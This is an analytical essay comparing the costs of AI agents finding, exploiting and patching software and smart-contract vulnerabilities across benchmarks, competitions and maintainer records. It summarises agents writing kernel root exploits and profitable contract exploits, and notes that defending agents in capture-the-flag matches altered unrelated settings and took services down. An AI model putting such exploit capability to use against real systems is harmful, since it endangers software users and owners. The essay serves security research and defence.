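While reading the reports from the runs with the longer input, Heelan also noticed a similar, previously unknown flaw in the code for logging off. A search that does badly at finding one chosen flaw can still find others, so its success rate on a benchmark flaw may understate its worth. Heelan put the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. If reading each report cost $50, each real finding would cost $2,550 in reading, twice what OpenAI later paid in compute for a kernel vulnerability with a working exploit. OpenAI's agents did most of this checking themselves by running a test program for each possible flaw.

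Repeated runs also helped Heelan with the repair. The new flaw made him realise that his proposed fix for the first was insufficient, because a second connection could still use the released memory. He then found that some of o3's earlier reports contained the same mistake, while others identified the problem. A maintainer who paid for several reports on the same flaw could compare the proposed fixes, but would have to read carefully through reports that were mostly false alarms.

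### Better models or more compute?

The return to compute is what a larger budget adds when the model, harness and target stay the same. Prices have fallen quickly, but the drop doesn't measure this return, because a better model can lower the price even if extra compute adds little.

OpenAI's kernel searches differed in both model and budget. Radar Digital reports that a July 2026 run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $513,690 and exploited 166 distinct vulnerabilities of the same kind.

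| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Cost of the run | $513,690 | $1,213,430 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities with a root exploit | 166 | 948 |
| Cost per vulnerability | $3,095 | $1,280 |

The number of vulnerabilities rose by a factor of 5.7, while the budget rose by a factor of 2.4. If GPT-5.6 Sol's finds had grown in proportion to its budget, it would have found about 392 with the October budget. Something other than the budget would then have to account for the remaining factor, which is also 2.4. If returns diminished, it would have found fewer than 392, and the remaining factor would be larger, up to the full 5.7 if the extra money added nothing.

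The better model probably explains most of that factor of 2.4 to 5.7, but the harness may also have improved, and the agents might have searched different areas of the kernel. Developers also fixed flaws and added security improvements in the three months between the runs, which made the October search harder. The lower bound of 2.4 would be wrong if returns increased with the budget. That is possible if agents shared what they learned, because a new exploitation technique can work on many flaws. OpenAI identified at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted.

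Irregular's tests on real software and hardware provide a partial check on the range estimated from the kernel runs. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based. Irregular reports that success rates rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 15% to 30% on medium ones. These increases, by factors of 4.5 and 2, are close to the estimated range. The agreement is only rough, because success rates and numbers of vulnerabilities are different measures.

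Heelan's experiment separates the two effects more cleanly, since each model had 100 runs on the same code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found the login flaw, Sonnet 3.7 found it three times, and o3 found it eight times. A model that succeeds 3% of the time needs about 2.7 runs to reach an 8% chance, so switching from Sonnet 3.7 to o3 helped about as much as multiplying the number of runs by 2.7. With samples this small, two equally good models would differ by at least five successes about one time in six.

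In a similar but much larger comparison at Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth. On ten fully patched targets, it reached the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next.

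Mythos Preview found a little more than twice as many low-level crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of runs. It costs five times as much per token, so each crash cost about twice as much to find, if the runs were of similar length. But Mythos Preview also achieved complete control in ten cases, which neither older model did in 7,000 runs.

In Xint's V8 test, the successful models cost less to run than the one that failed, so more compute can't explain their success. The improvement came from the models or from whatever else Xint changed between tests. The size of the improvement is hard to judge. The $350 run failed, so it doesn't show what success would have cost with that model, which might have succeeded on a second attempt or never. The tenfold fall from $43 to $4.24 in about two months is for one flaw, and Xint highlighted the cheapest success among seven models. Xint sells vulnerability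 discovery, so it has a reason to feature the bug with the most dramatic decline. It also dates the original failure both to May and to eight months before the latest test, which can't both be right if that test was in September.

### The searches nobody published

Companies are more likely to publish a search that found something, so published prices can understate what it costs to find a flaw. Suppose 20 teams each spend $5,000 on a different program, and each has a 10% chance of finding a flaw worth announcing. On average two teams succeed, and each publishes a price of $5,000. Together the 20 teams spent $100,000, or $50,000 per flaw, which is ten times the published price even though the published figures are accurate.

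This affects OpenAI's figure less than an announcement about one bug, because the figure includes every failure within a large run. But OpenAI still chose which run to publish and which software to search. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models, and both benefit if readers conclude that defenders need their products.

In the one large failure Anthropic published, Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times without producing a working remote exploit. It found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's several layers of defence kept it from exploiting them. If each scan cost about as much as an OpenBSD run, 3,000 scans would have cost roughly $60,000. The same model did write local exploits, which require existing access to the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it chained two to four vulnerabilities to get root. The cost of a local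 kernel exploit is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a remote one, which may not have been possible at that budget.

Published figures could also overstate what attacks cost, because criminals and intelligence agencies do not announce what they find or what they paid. Some of them may search neglected software, where flaws are much cheaper to find than in the Linux kernel or OpenBSD.

The published prices also come mostly from memory errors, which tools can detect automatically. Logic bugs break the implicit rules for how software should work, for example by letting someone log in without a password, but they do not crash it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Mythos Preview has found many such bugs, including some that let a stranger become an administrator,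 but Carlini and colleagues say that these bugs lack the near-perfect check that a crash provides. Each report therefore needs more review, so $1,280 or $490 per finding may be far too low for logic bugs.

None of these searches measured how many flaws it missed. Two independent searches of the same code could give an estimate. Suppose the first finds 900 flaws, the second finds 800, and 600 appear in both. The second search found two thirds of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about two thirds of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 1,200. Together the searches found 1,100 distinct flaws, so they missed about 100. The real total would be higher, because both searches tend to find the same easy flaws.

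OpenAI's two runs are weaker evidence on this point, but they suggest that a search can miss many vulnerabilities. A search of the kernel in July cost half a million dollars and found 166 vulnerabilities, and another in October found 948. Three months of new code is unlikely to account for most of the 948, so hundreds of them were probably already there in July.

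## Tests that price attack and defence on the same targets

OpenAI's figure of about $1,280 per Linux vulnerability covered finding, exploiting and patching together, so it doesn't show what an attacker and a maintainer would each have paid. A few studies have had agents both attack and defend the same software, or have priced the same search for both sides. These studies come closest to measuring the exchange ratio directly.

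### Forty flaws with known bounties

Many organisations pay bounties to outsiders who report vulnerabilities in their software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) collects 40 such vulnerabilities from 25 real systems, with bounties from $10 to $30,485, and turns each into three tasks. In the Detect task, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and must find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it. In the Exploit task, it gets a description of one vulnerability and must write the exploit. In the Patch task, it gets details of the vulnerability and must repair the code. A patch counts as successful if a reference exploit stops working and the system still passes tests of its normal functions.

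Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. Three were commercial coding agents (Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's Codex with o3 and with o4-mini), and five used a simple custom harness. The table shows each agent's reported token cost divided by its number of successes. The reported costs appear to be totals for all 40 tasks, because the custom agents' limits on calls and tokens would have kept the cost of a single task far below those figures.

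| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched | Cost per exploit | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 | 23 | 35 | $1.74 | $2.34 |
| Codex, o3 | 5 | 19 | 36 | $1.79 | $1.25 |
| Codex, o4-mini | 2 | 13 | 36 | $1.15 | $0.58 |
| Custom, o3 | 0 | 15 | 14 | $13.07 | $21.29 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 27 | 24 | $2.33 | $2.75 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0 | 22 | 20 | $0.23 | $1.45 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 16 | 18 | $0.63 | $2.06 |
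| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 15 | 20 | $1.33 | $2.25 |
| All eight | 13 | 150 | 203 | $2.55 | $3.07 |

Finding a vulnerability was by far the most expensive job. The eight agents spent $1,174 on the Detect tasks and succeeded 13 times, or about $90 per success. Each success included a working exploit, so an attacker starting from nothing would have paid about $90. A defender would have paid the same for the search and only about $3 more for a patch, or about $93 in total. These figures are for one flaw, but a defender wants to find them all, and the best agent found only 5 of the 40.

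The coding agents look much better at defence than at attack, but this depends on the harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet patched 24 flaws in the custom harness and 35 in Claude Code, while its exploits fell from 27 to 23. With o3, moving from the custom harness to a coding agent raised patches from 14 to 36 and exploits from 15 to 19. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help with repairs but not necessarily with exploits. Refusals may also have lowered the attack scores, and a criminal would look for a model that doesn't refuse. Codex refused to continue 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini.

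One experiment comes close to varying the compute used to find flaws. When Zhang and colleagues told agents which standard type of weakness to look for, the bounties on the flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. They liken this to using more inference compute, because there are fewer than 1,000 standard types and an agent could try each in turn. The 40 flaws cover 27 types, so even an agent that tried only those types would use up to 27 times as much compute to find flaws worth less than twice as much in bounties.

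BountyBench otherwise compared attack and defence at only one budget. The models it tested date from early 2025 or before, and current models would find far more of the flaws.

### One budget for finding and fixing

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested defence alone. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities autonomously. The targets were open-source projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already fuzzes. Systems sometimes had to search a whole codebase and sometimes only a change to it. Teams could not touch their systems after installing them on the competition's servers.

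*ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that each team in the scored final of June 2025 had $135,000 to spend, split into separate budgets for language models and cloud computing. Teams scored points for both discoveries and patches. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers checked the patches by hand after the competition.

Much like a maintainer, each team had to divide its budget between finding flaws and fixing them. At BountyBench's prices, nearly all of the money would have gone on finding them. But the competition had no attackers, and every team had the same budget, so the scores can't show how many more repairs another $135,000 would have bought. Rerunning the same systems on the same projects with half the budget, and then with double, would give a direct estimate.

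### Attackers and defenders in the same match

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set agents against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines. Each team ran one agent to break into the other team's machine and another to defend its own, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had its machine's administrator password, while the attacking agent had only its target's internet address. The 46 teams achieved the following results.

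| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and every service stayed available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence was well ahead only when the services didn't have to stay available. In 14 of the 25 cases where the agent patched something, the machine lost some availability during the match. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. A company can't use a repair that takes down its website, so the 23.9% is the more realistic figure.

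The remaining gap, 28.3% for attack against 23.9% for defence, is not statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues interpret this as near-parity, but 23 matches are too few to establish that. The confidence interval runs from a 13.6-point lead for defence to a 22.3-point lead for attack, and the two teams in a match used the same type of machine and the same model, so the 46 results are not fully independent. Attack success and defence failure are also not equivalent. A defending agent that patched one flaw counted as successful even if the attacker got in through another, and an attacking agent may have failed because of a patch or because it ran out of time. People also had to redirect agents that got stuck.

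The study recorded what each team spent, $194 in total, but not how the money was divided between its attacking and defending agents. If half went to each, a break-in cost about $7.50, a patch about $3.90, and a patch that kept all services running about $8.80. A different split could easily make a break-in more expensive than a patch that kept all services running.

Every match had the same time limit, so the study doesn't show how either side's results change with more time. Teams also used few tokens, averaging about 300,000 across both agents, while AISI's flag tasks allowed 50 million per attempt and success was still rising at that limit. Longer matches might help attackers, who rarely got further than the first break-in, but would also give defenders time to test their repairs.

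### Five tries at a smart contract

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. Anyone can send it instructions, so a flaw may let a stranger withdraw the funds directly. This makes attack and defence easier to price than in most software. A thief gets what the contract pays out, and someone who reports the flaw may get a bounty.

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a language model tools for reading a contract's code and current state. The model writes an exploit, and A1 runs it on a private copy of the blockchain. If the exploit makes no profit, the model receives feedback on what went wrong and writes another, for up to five iterations in all. Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice on each of 36 contracts with known real-world exploits. The table shows how success varied with the number of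 iterations.

| Iterations allowed | Average of six models | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 17.1% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 51.4% |
| 5 | 28.7% | 54.2% |

The second, third, fourth and fifth iterations added an average of 9.7, 3.7, 5.1 and 2.8 percentage points, which Gervais and Zhou describe as diminishing returns. But the gain per doubling of iterations is nearly constant: 9.7 points from one iteration to two, 8.8 from two to four, and a rate of 8.7 per doubling for the fifth. The average curve is therefore close to log-linear, like many of the curves for flag tasks and repeated sampling. The strongest model, o3-pro, flattened sooner, gaining 23.6 points from its first doubling and 13.9 from its second.

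The 432 runs cost $335 and produced 124 exploits, or about $2.70 each. A success cost about $6.60 with o3-pro and about 80 cents with o3, which succeeded in 43.1% of runs. Ten of the 36 contracts were not solved by any model. Exploiting at least one of them required time to pass on the blockchain, which the harness didn't readily allow, so more iterations would probably not have helped.

A defender can use the same search to find and report a flaw before a thief finds it. Gervais and Zhou estimated the chance of this by comparing A1's running times with how long 19 of the flaws had existed before the real attacks. Half had existed for more than 24 days. If the search began as soon as the flaw appeared, o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit in time. If it began a week later, the chance fell by more than half, to 21.0%. The paper's abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89%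 to 6–21%, but the first range is only the chance that A1 finished in time, while the second is the chance that it also found an exploit.

### Why attackers break even first

Gervais and Zhou also calculate what happens if attackers and defenders both have A1. Every scan costs c, a share ρ of contracts is exploitable, and an exploit is worth V. The two sides are equally likely to find a flaw first. An attacker who gets there first takes V, while a defender gets a bounty, which is a fraction b of V. The expected profit per scan is therefore

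attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c.

Setting each to zero gives the exploit value at which a side breaks even, which is 2c/ρ for the attacker and 2c/(bρ) for the defender. With a scan cost of $3, one exploitable contract in 1,000 and a 10% bounty, the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the defender at $60,000. (The $3 looks low, because an average o3-pro run cost $3.59. That price would give about $7,200 and $72,000.)

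The tenfold gap comes entirely from the bounty. The scan cost and the share of exploitable contracts affect both break-even values equally, so they don't change the ratio. If only one contract in 100,000 were exploitable, the attacker would break even at $600,000 and the defender at $6 million. These figures are correct only if a scan always finds an existing flaw. At o3-pro's success rate of 54%, both would nearly double and the gap would still be tenfold.

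The gap can change if the two sides differ in more than their rewards. Let the attacker pay c_A per scan and find the flaw first with probability w_A, and let c_D and w_D be the same quantities for the defender. The defender's break-even value divided by the attacker's is then

(1/b) × (c_D/c_A) × (w_A/w_D).

The gap closes when this equals one. That would happen if bounties paid the full value of the exploit, if scans cost defenders 30 cents while attackers still paid $3, or if defenders found ten of every eleven flaws first. In the last case, both sides would break even at $33,000. Defenders can lower their costs by scanning only the contracts most likely to have flaws, but attackers can do the same.

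The gap may not exist for the contract's owner. Gervais and Zhou suggest offering A1 to owners, for whom preventing a theft is worth all of V rather than a tenth of it. An owner who scans before launch also avoids the race with attackers. On the same assumptions, and if a thief would certainly have found the flaw, the scan pays for itself when the contract holds more than $3,000, half the attacker's figure. If each repair costs $500, the threshold rises only to $3,500, because the owner pays for a repair only when the scan finds something.

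The calculation therefore mainly concerns the incentives of outsiders who live on bounties, though it still matters for contracts whose owners don't scan them. A thief who takes $100,000 can pay for 33,000 more scans, while somebody who reports the same flaw for $10,000 can pay for 3,300. The calculation slightly overstates the thief's gain, since it leaves out the cost of laundering the money and the risk of prison.

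### Scanning 2,849 contracts

The break-even values depend on how common exploitable contracts are, which Gervais and Zhou assumed. Xiao, Killian and colleagues estimated it in a joint project of the MATS research programme and Anthropic. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. With eight attempts per contract, ten models together exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated money. The contracts were already known to be vulnerable, so the result leaves out the cost of searching for vulnerable ones.

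In October 2025, the researchers included that cost by scanning 2,849 recently launched contracts that had no known flaws and at least $1,000 each available to trade. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. GPT-5 found two flaws, and exploiting both would have yielded $3,694. The search therefore cost $1,738 per flaw, which would have left an average profit of $109 on each.

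With only two finds and such a small profit, we can't tell whether this kind of search usually makes money. The data are consistent with a true cost anywhere from about $480 to $14,000 per flaw. But the rate of exploitable contracts, 0.07%, is close to the 0.1% in A1's calculation. A defender would also have earned far less than an attacker from the same scan, receiving $369 from a 10% bounty after spending $3,476 on scanning.

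Even that may be optimistic, because nobody was available to pay a bounty. One developer never answered the researchers, and they found no way to contact the other. Someone independent of the researchers rescued the money in the first contract. A real attacker used the second flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of attempts per contract, though only for attack. They found that newer models gained less from repeated runs than models from a year earlier, and think this is because newer models find the best approach more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that newer models gained less from splitting a budget into several attempts. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit also fell by 70%, so the same money bought about 3.4 times as many exploits. An owner checking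 a contract before launch would benefit from the same saving.

Anthropic updated the benchmark in May 2026 with 12 exploits that had come to light since January. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, with up to eight attempts at each, and took $35 million in simulation. The next best model took about $20 million. These totals are a poor measure of the return on compute, because they depend on how much money a few large contracts held. In the original benchmark, two contracts accounted for 92% of the value that models took from contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. The update has no scanning costs and no patching task.

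### Finding, patching and exploiting contracts

EVMbench does include patching. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built the benchmark from serious flaws found in real smart contract audits, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* announced it in February 2026. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores at launch. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and patched 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score for finding them, 45.6%.

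Some of the gap between the 72% exploit score and the 41.5% patch score may come from the choice of flaws, rather than from attacking contracts being easier than repairing them. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that the exploit and patch tests use smaller sets of flaws than the detection test, and those two sets may also differ from each other.

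The tests also differ in how they establish success. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), a language model judges the detection reports, the exploit test checks a local blockchain for changes such as money moving between accounts, and a patch has to stop the exploits without breaking the contract's original tests. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found at least four flaws in the dataset, all rated high severity, that nobody could exploit in practice. Reporting one of those would raise an agent's detection score without improving security.

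According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, the benchmark's creators concluded that finding vulnerabilities was the main bottleneck, more than repairing or exploiting them. Agents sometimes stopped looking after finding one. More compute might help if the harness made agents keep searching, but the scores above don't test this.

A newer benchmark with later models shows a similar pattern. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws its tests from 541 real attacks on contracts across nine blockchains. The best scores were 37.5% for detection, 43.7% for exploitation and 23.4% for patching. On the 200 exploit cases, Codex with GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulation at a cost of $2.39 per case, or $478 in total. If Codex earned the 43.7% exploitation score, and that score is roughly a success rate, each success cost about $5.50. As in the main part of SCONE-bench, this excludes the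 cost of searching.

### The curve nobody has matched

The best scores in these tests put attack and defence in different orders.

| Test | Finding | Exploiting | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.5% | 67.5% | 90% |
| Capture-the-flag matches | 60.9% | 28.3% | 54.3% (23.9% with services running) |
| EVMbench | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| CyberChainBench | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

Agents did better at patching than exploiting in the first two tests and worse in the other two. The tests differed in their models and software, and also in the help they gave agents. BountyBench gave the agent details of the flaw before asking for a patch. If discovery is the bottleneck in EVMbench, its agents may have failed to patch many flaws because they hadn't found them. In the matches, the defending agent started with full control of its machine.

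Patching scores are also less certain than exploit scores because, as *CWE-bench* (2026) notes, a repair is harder to check. BountyBench tests each patch against one exploit, so a patch that passes may still leave another route of attack open. Testing against more exploits could lower the 90% score, even without human review of the code.

All four tests score attack and defence, but none shows how both scores would change with a larger budget. A1 and SCONE-bench varied the number of tries, but only for exploits. Equal scores at one budget can correspond to very different exchange ratios. Suppose that agents patch 60% of flaws for $1 per flaw and exploit 60% of the rest, also for $1 per flaw. The attacker can then exploit 24% of all flaws. If doubling the attacker's budget raises its success rate to 70%, the defender has to patch 65.7% of flaws to keep the total at 24%.

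The cost of those extra 5.7 points depends on how much the defender's score rises with spending, even when the starting scores and price are the same. If each doubling of the patching budget adds 5 points, the defender needs about $1.20 more per flaw, which is an exchange ratio of 1.2. If each doubling adds only 2 points, the defender needs about $6.20 more, for a ratio of 6.2.

None of these studies measured how success at exploiting and patching scales with tokens for the same flaws and models. BountyBench would be a good place to start, because it has both tasks for every flaw and its code and run logs are public. Its agents had up to three attempts at each task, so the logs may already contain enough data to compare how much the second and third attempts added to exploiting and to patching. Covering a wider range would need new runs at several token budgets, and each patch would have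 to be tested against exploits that the patching agent had never seen.

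## What vulnerability records and maintainers report

Benchmarks stop when a patch passes its tests. Public records cover part of what happens next, as maintainers review and release the patch and users install it. Most known vulnerabilities get an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. Other databases record when a vendor released a fix or when an attack first became known.

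### A decade of records

In *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared vulnerability records with what people expected AI to change. They drew seven expected consequences from 503 statements by AI companies, maintainers, government agencies and researchers. They then checked these against more than 300,000 CVE records, Chrome's bug tracker, collections of public exploit code, and a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outsiders' reports to vendors. For data on attacks, they used a catalogue of exploited flaws from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

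The CVE list gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical in severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Serious bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, although Lbath and colleagues could date only 2% to 3% of the flaws outside the Linux kernel.

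The delays before release and before CISA listing barely changed. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from a Zero Day Initiative report to a release was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter contains only 28 fixed cases. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year since 2022.

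The steady repair time is limited evidence about whether better tools have sped up repairs, because the Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days, and a vendor that works to the deadline will take a little under 120 days whatever its tools can do. Also, none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system with the discovery. In Chrome's records, by contrast, the median time to fix outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026, and reports that named an AI finder took 16 to 26 days.

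If the number of reports rises and the delay stays the same, vendors also have more work to do. A vendor that receives 100 valid reports a month and takes three months to handle each has 300 open at once. With 230 reports a month and the same delay, it has 690 open and must finish 130 more each month. The number of CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8. Vendors usually publish a record when the fix is ready, so much of that increase is probably an increase in completed repairs.

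### From a report to a protected user

More compute speeds up some steps of remediation much more than others.

| Step | What mainly limits its speed |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the flaw | Compute, if a program can check the result |
| Removing duplicates | Compute within one search, but secrecy between separate searchers |
| Drafting and testing a patch | Compute, plus knowledge of how the software should behave |
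| Reviewing the patch | Maintainers' time |
| Releasing it | Maintainers' time and the release schedule |
| Installing it | Users and their administrators |

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives examples from both ends of this table. In this programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws in open-source projects. They built a fuzzing lab in less than a day and estimate that it would have taken several weeks by hand. They also compared implementations of the same protocol in days instead of weeks or months, because the models wrote the code that connected the implementations.

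The engineers nevertheless checked every finding by hand before a maintainer saw it, because the models also produced many false positives. They reproduced the evidence, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. According to Lbath and colleagues, by November 2026 the programme had reported 2,118 flaws, projects had fixed 506 of them, and maintainers had merged 69% of the patches the programme submitted. If every fix came from one of those patches, the programme had submitted about 730 patches, or roughly one for every three reports. Many reports would then still have been waiting for a patch rather than for a maintainer's decision.

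OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that a person also checked every exploit and patch at the end of OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. If each of the 948 patches took two hours to check, the checking took about 1,900 hours, or a year's work for one person. The agents had needed only 12 hours to report all the possible flaws they found. Kernel maintainers then had to review the patches themselves, and OpenAI says the maintainers are moving quickly.

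Installing a patch can take longer than all the steps before it. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which patches for ordinary desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. They also cite Verizon's finding that organisations fully repaired only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Automatic updates help somewhat. In one study, half the vulnerable machines had the patch after 27 days with silent updates, compared with 41 days with manual ones. The two-week gain came from changing a default setting and needed no extra compute.

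Users can also reduce the damage before a patch arrives by hardening their systems. OpenNET reports that 21 of OpenAI's root exploits worked on the hardened version of Linux that Google uses for its kernelCTF contest. If OpenAI tried all 948 vulnerabilities on that version, the hardening blocked about 98% of them.

### False reports, then too many good ones

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, has described both problems. According to Lbath and colleagues, he found most reports invalid in July 2025 and described a high volume of good ones in October 2026. Only about 5% of curl's reports in 2025 proved correct, and Stenberg announced the end of its bug bounty in January 2026. He now sees mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. At the encryption library wolfSSL, 97% of reports were valid.

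More accurate reports let maintainers confirm each real flaw much faster. If reading a report takes half an hour, a maintainer spends ten hours per real flaw when 5% of reports are correct, and about half an hour when 97% are. Total work can still grow, because maintainers also have to repair each real flaw.

The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024, according to a comment by kernel developer Willy Tarreau that Willison (2026) republished. The number then rose to about ten a week, and the whole increase was AI-written junk. By spring 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers. Duplicate reports, which the list had never received before, were arriving daily.

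A bug report can be correct without describing a security problem. The Linux kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, explains that most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs whose finders misunderstood what the kernel tries to protect against. Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed some of the duplicate reports on secrecy, since people who report privately can't see each other's reports. Finders can use more compute to remove duplicates from their own results, but only the maintainers can see when two finders have reported the same bug.

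The flood has also led to many more fixes. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed per kernel release has risen to nearly 2,000, after several years at about 500. In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*, Torvalds calls the extra work "short-term pain" that leads to better software, but warns that it can burn out small teams and lone maintainers. Such teams are common. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

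Mozilla, which makes Firefox, shows how many security bugs a better-staffed project can fix. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects its figures. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mythos Preview later identified 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed for Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. It had connected the model to its existing systems for fuzzing, removing duplicates, tracking bugs, testing patches and preparing releases.

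### Did later searches find fewer bugs?

In both Firefox and the Linux kernel, which OpenAI searched twice, a later search with a stronger model found many more flaws than an earlier one. Neither comparison shows what a second search with the same model would have found.

Tarreau thought that people might be reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones, and so clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, quotes this guess and adds that it requires checking new code before developers merge it. The daily duplicate reports partly support the guess, because overlap between independent searches suggests that they have already found much of what they can find, though a better model could find more.

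Public counts of vulnerabilities don't yet show a decline. CVE records were still rising in October 2026, and serious old bugs were still turning up. Lbath and colleagues point out that earlier research is divided. One study found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, while another found that they became rarer in OpenBSD after years of audits. Stenberg and others argue that fixing bugs one at a time will not eliminate all of a project's bugs.

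### Is repair now the limit?

Pesoli and colleagues use the word "bugonomics" for the costs and incentives of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They argue that AI has made suspected flaws cheap, and that the scarce resource is now the capacity to check them, repair them and ship the result. Their cost equations can be condensed into one. Let g be the cost of generating a candidate report, v the cost of checking it, and π the share of candidates that prove to be real. Let r be the cost of preparing a patch with tests, and t the cost of the maintainer's own review. The cost per accepted fix is then

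(g + v)/π + r + t.

Suppose that a candidate costs $10 to generate and $50 to check, and that patch preparation and review together cost $300. Each accepted fix then costs $1,500 if 5% of candidates are real, and about $362 if 97% are. Free tokens would reduce the $362 only to about $352. Cheaper compute therefore saves little once most reports are correct, unless it also replaces some of the human work in v, r and t.

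Repair capacity is a separate constraint from cost. If a team can repair 100 flaws a month and receives 200 valid reports, finding another 100 flaws protects nobody that month, however little they cost to find. Lbath and colleagues measured how many reports in different programmes led to a fix.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, individually selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
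| OSS-Fuzz before AI agents, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| The kernel fuzzer syzbot before AI agents, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Programmes that sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers had low shares of them fixed, and syzbot had this problem before language models could search for bugs. But maintainers have also had little time to fix the newer programmes' reports. If Patch the Planet had sent its reports at an even rate since OpenAI announced it on June 22, and every fix took 100 days, only about 28% of the reports would have been fixed by early November, even if maintainers had neglected none. Its actual share of 24% is therefore weak evidence that maintainers are overloaded. The 5% share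 for Anthropic's direct reports is harder to explain by a lack of time, unless the company sent most of them recently.

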